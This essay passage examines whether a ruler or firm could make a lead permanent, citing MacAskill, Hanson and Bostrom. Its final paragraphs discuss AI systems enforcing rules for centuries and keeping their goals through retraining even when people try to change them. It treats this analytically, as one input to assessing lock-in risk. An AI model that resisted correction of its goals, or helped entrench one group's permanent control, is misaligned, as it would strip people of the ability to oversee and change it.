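MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

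Copies protect well against accidents but poorly against a flaw they all share. If such a flaw had a 0.1% chance per century of bringing the institution down, the institution would have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years but almost no chance of lasting a million. The scheme also depends on giving an AI exactly the intended goal, which developers cannot yet do reliably. And an original restarted after 1,000 years might not understand the disputes it has to settle.

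A regime would not have to solve all this at the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 95% chance of success, the regime would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps, or roughly 10,000 years, and its chance would keep falling after that. If the 5% risk of failure instead halved at each step, the regime would have about a 90% chance of never falling. Permanence therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking quickly, and a long run of success doesn't show that the risk will do so.

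In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson gives reasons to think the risk might grow. Large software systems become tangled and hard to change until somebody replaces them, and legal systems become more complicated in a similar way. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires have consistently risen and fallen. Without outside competition, people in government are also freer to concentrate on internal fights and enriching themselves.

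Competition normally limits this decay. Bostrom writes that other states overtake or invade a badly run state, its people emigrate, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A world with one ruler would have none of these checks. Decay would make that world poorer, but the ruler's share could fall only if someone else was left to gain from it. Hanson's examples are therefore stronger evidence that a lasting winner would govern badly than that it would lose its lead, unless the decay ended in a breakup. Bostrom thought a singleton could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

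### Recognising a lasting lead

A very large lead can still be temporary. People often call a lead permanent based only on its size, without showing what would stop rivals from closing it. One test is to ask what the group's share would be if everyone else had its technology tomorrow. Anthropic would lose its lead in AI and keep little more than its money and its contracts for computing power. The money could buy about 0.04% of the world's physical capital.

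The fall of every past empire is good evidence against a permanent lead only if the future leader has the same weaknesses. Those empires had mortal rulers and foreign rivals, and they could not inspect the minds of their officials.

The best evidence of a lasting lead would be control of something rivals could not copy or replace, such as most of the solar system's energy, and the ability to defend it against equally advanced opponents. Better models and higher revenue would be much weaker evidence. If the lead depended on AI systems enforcing the same rules for centuries, there should also be evidence that they keep their goals through many rounds of retraining, even when someone is trying to change them. Language models able to run even simple operations have existed for only a few years, so nobody could have tested this over even a decade.
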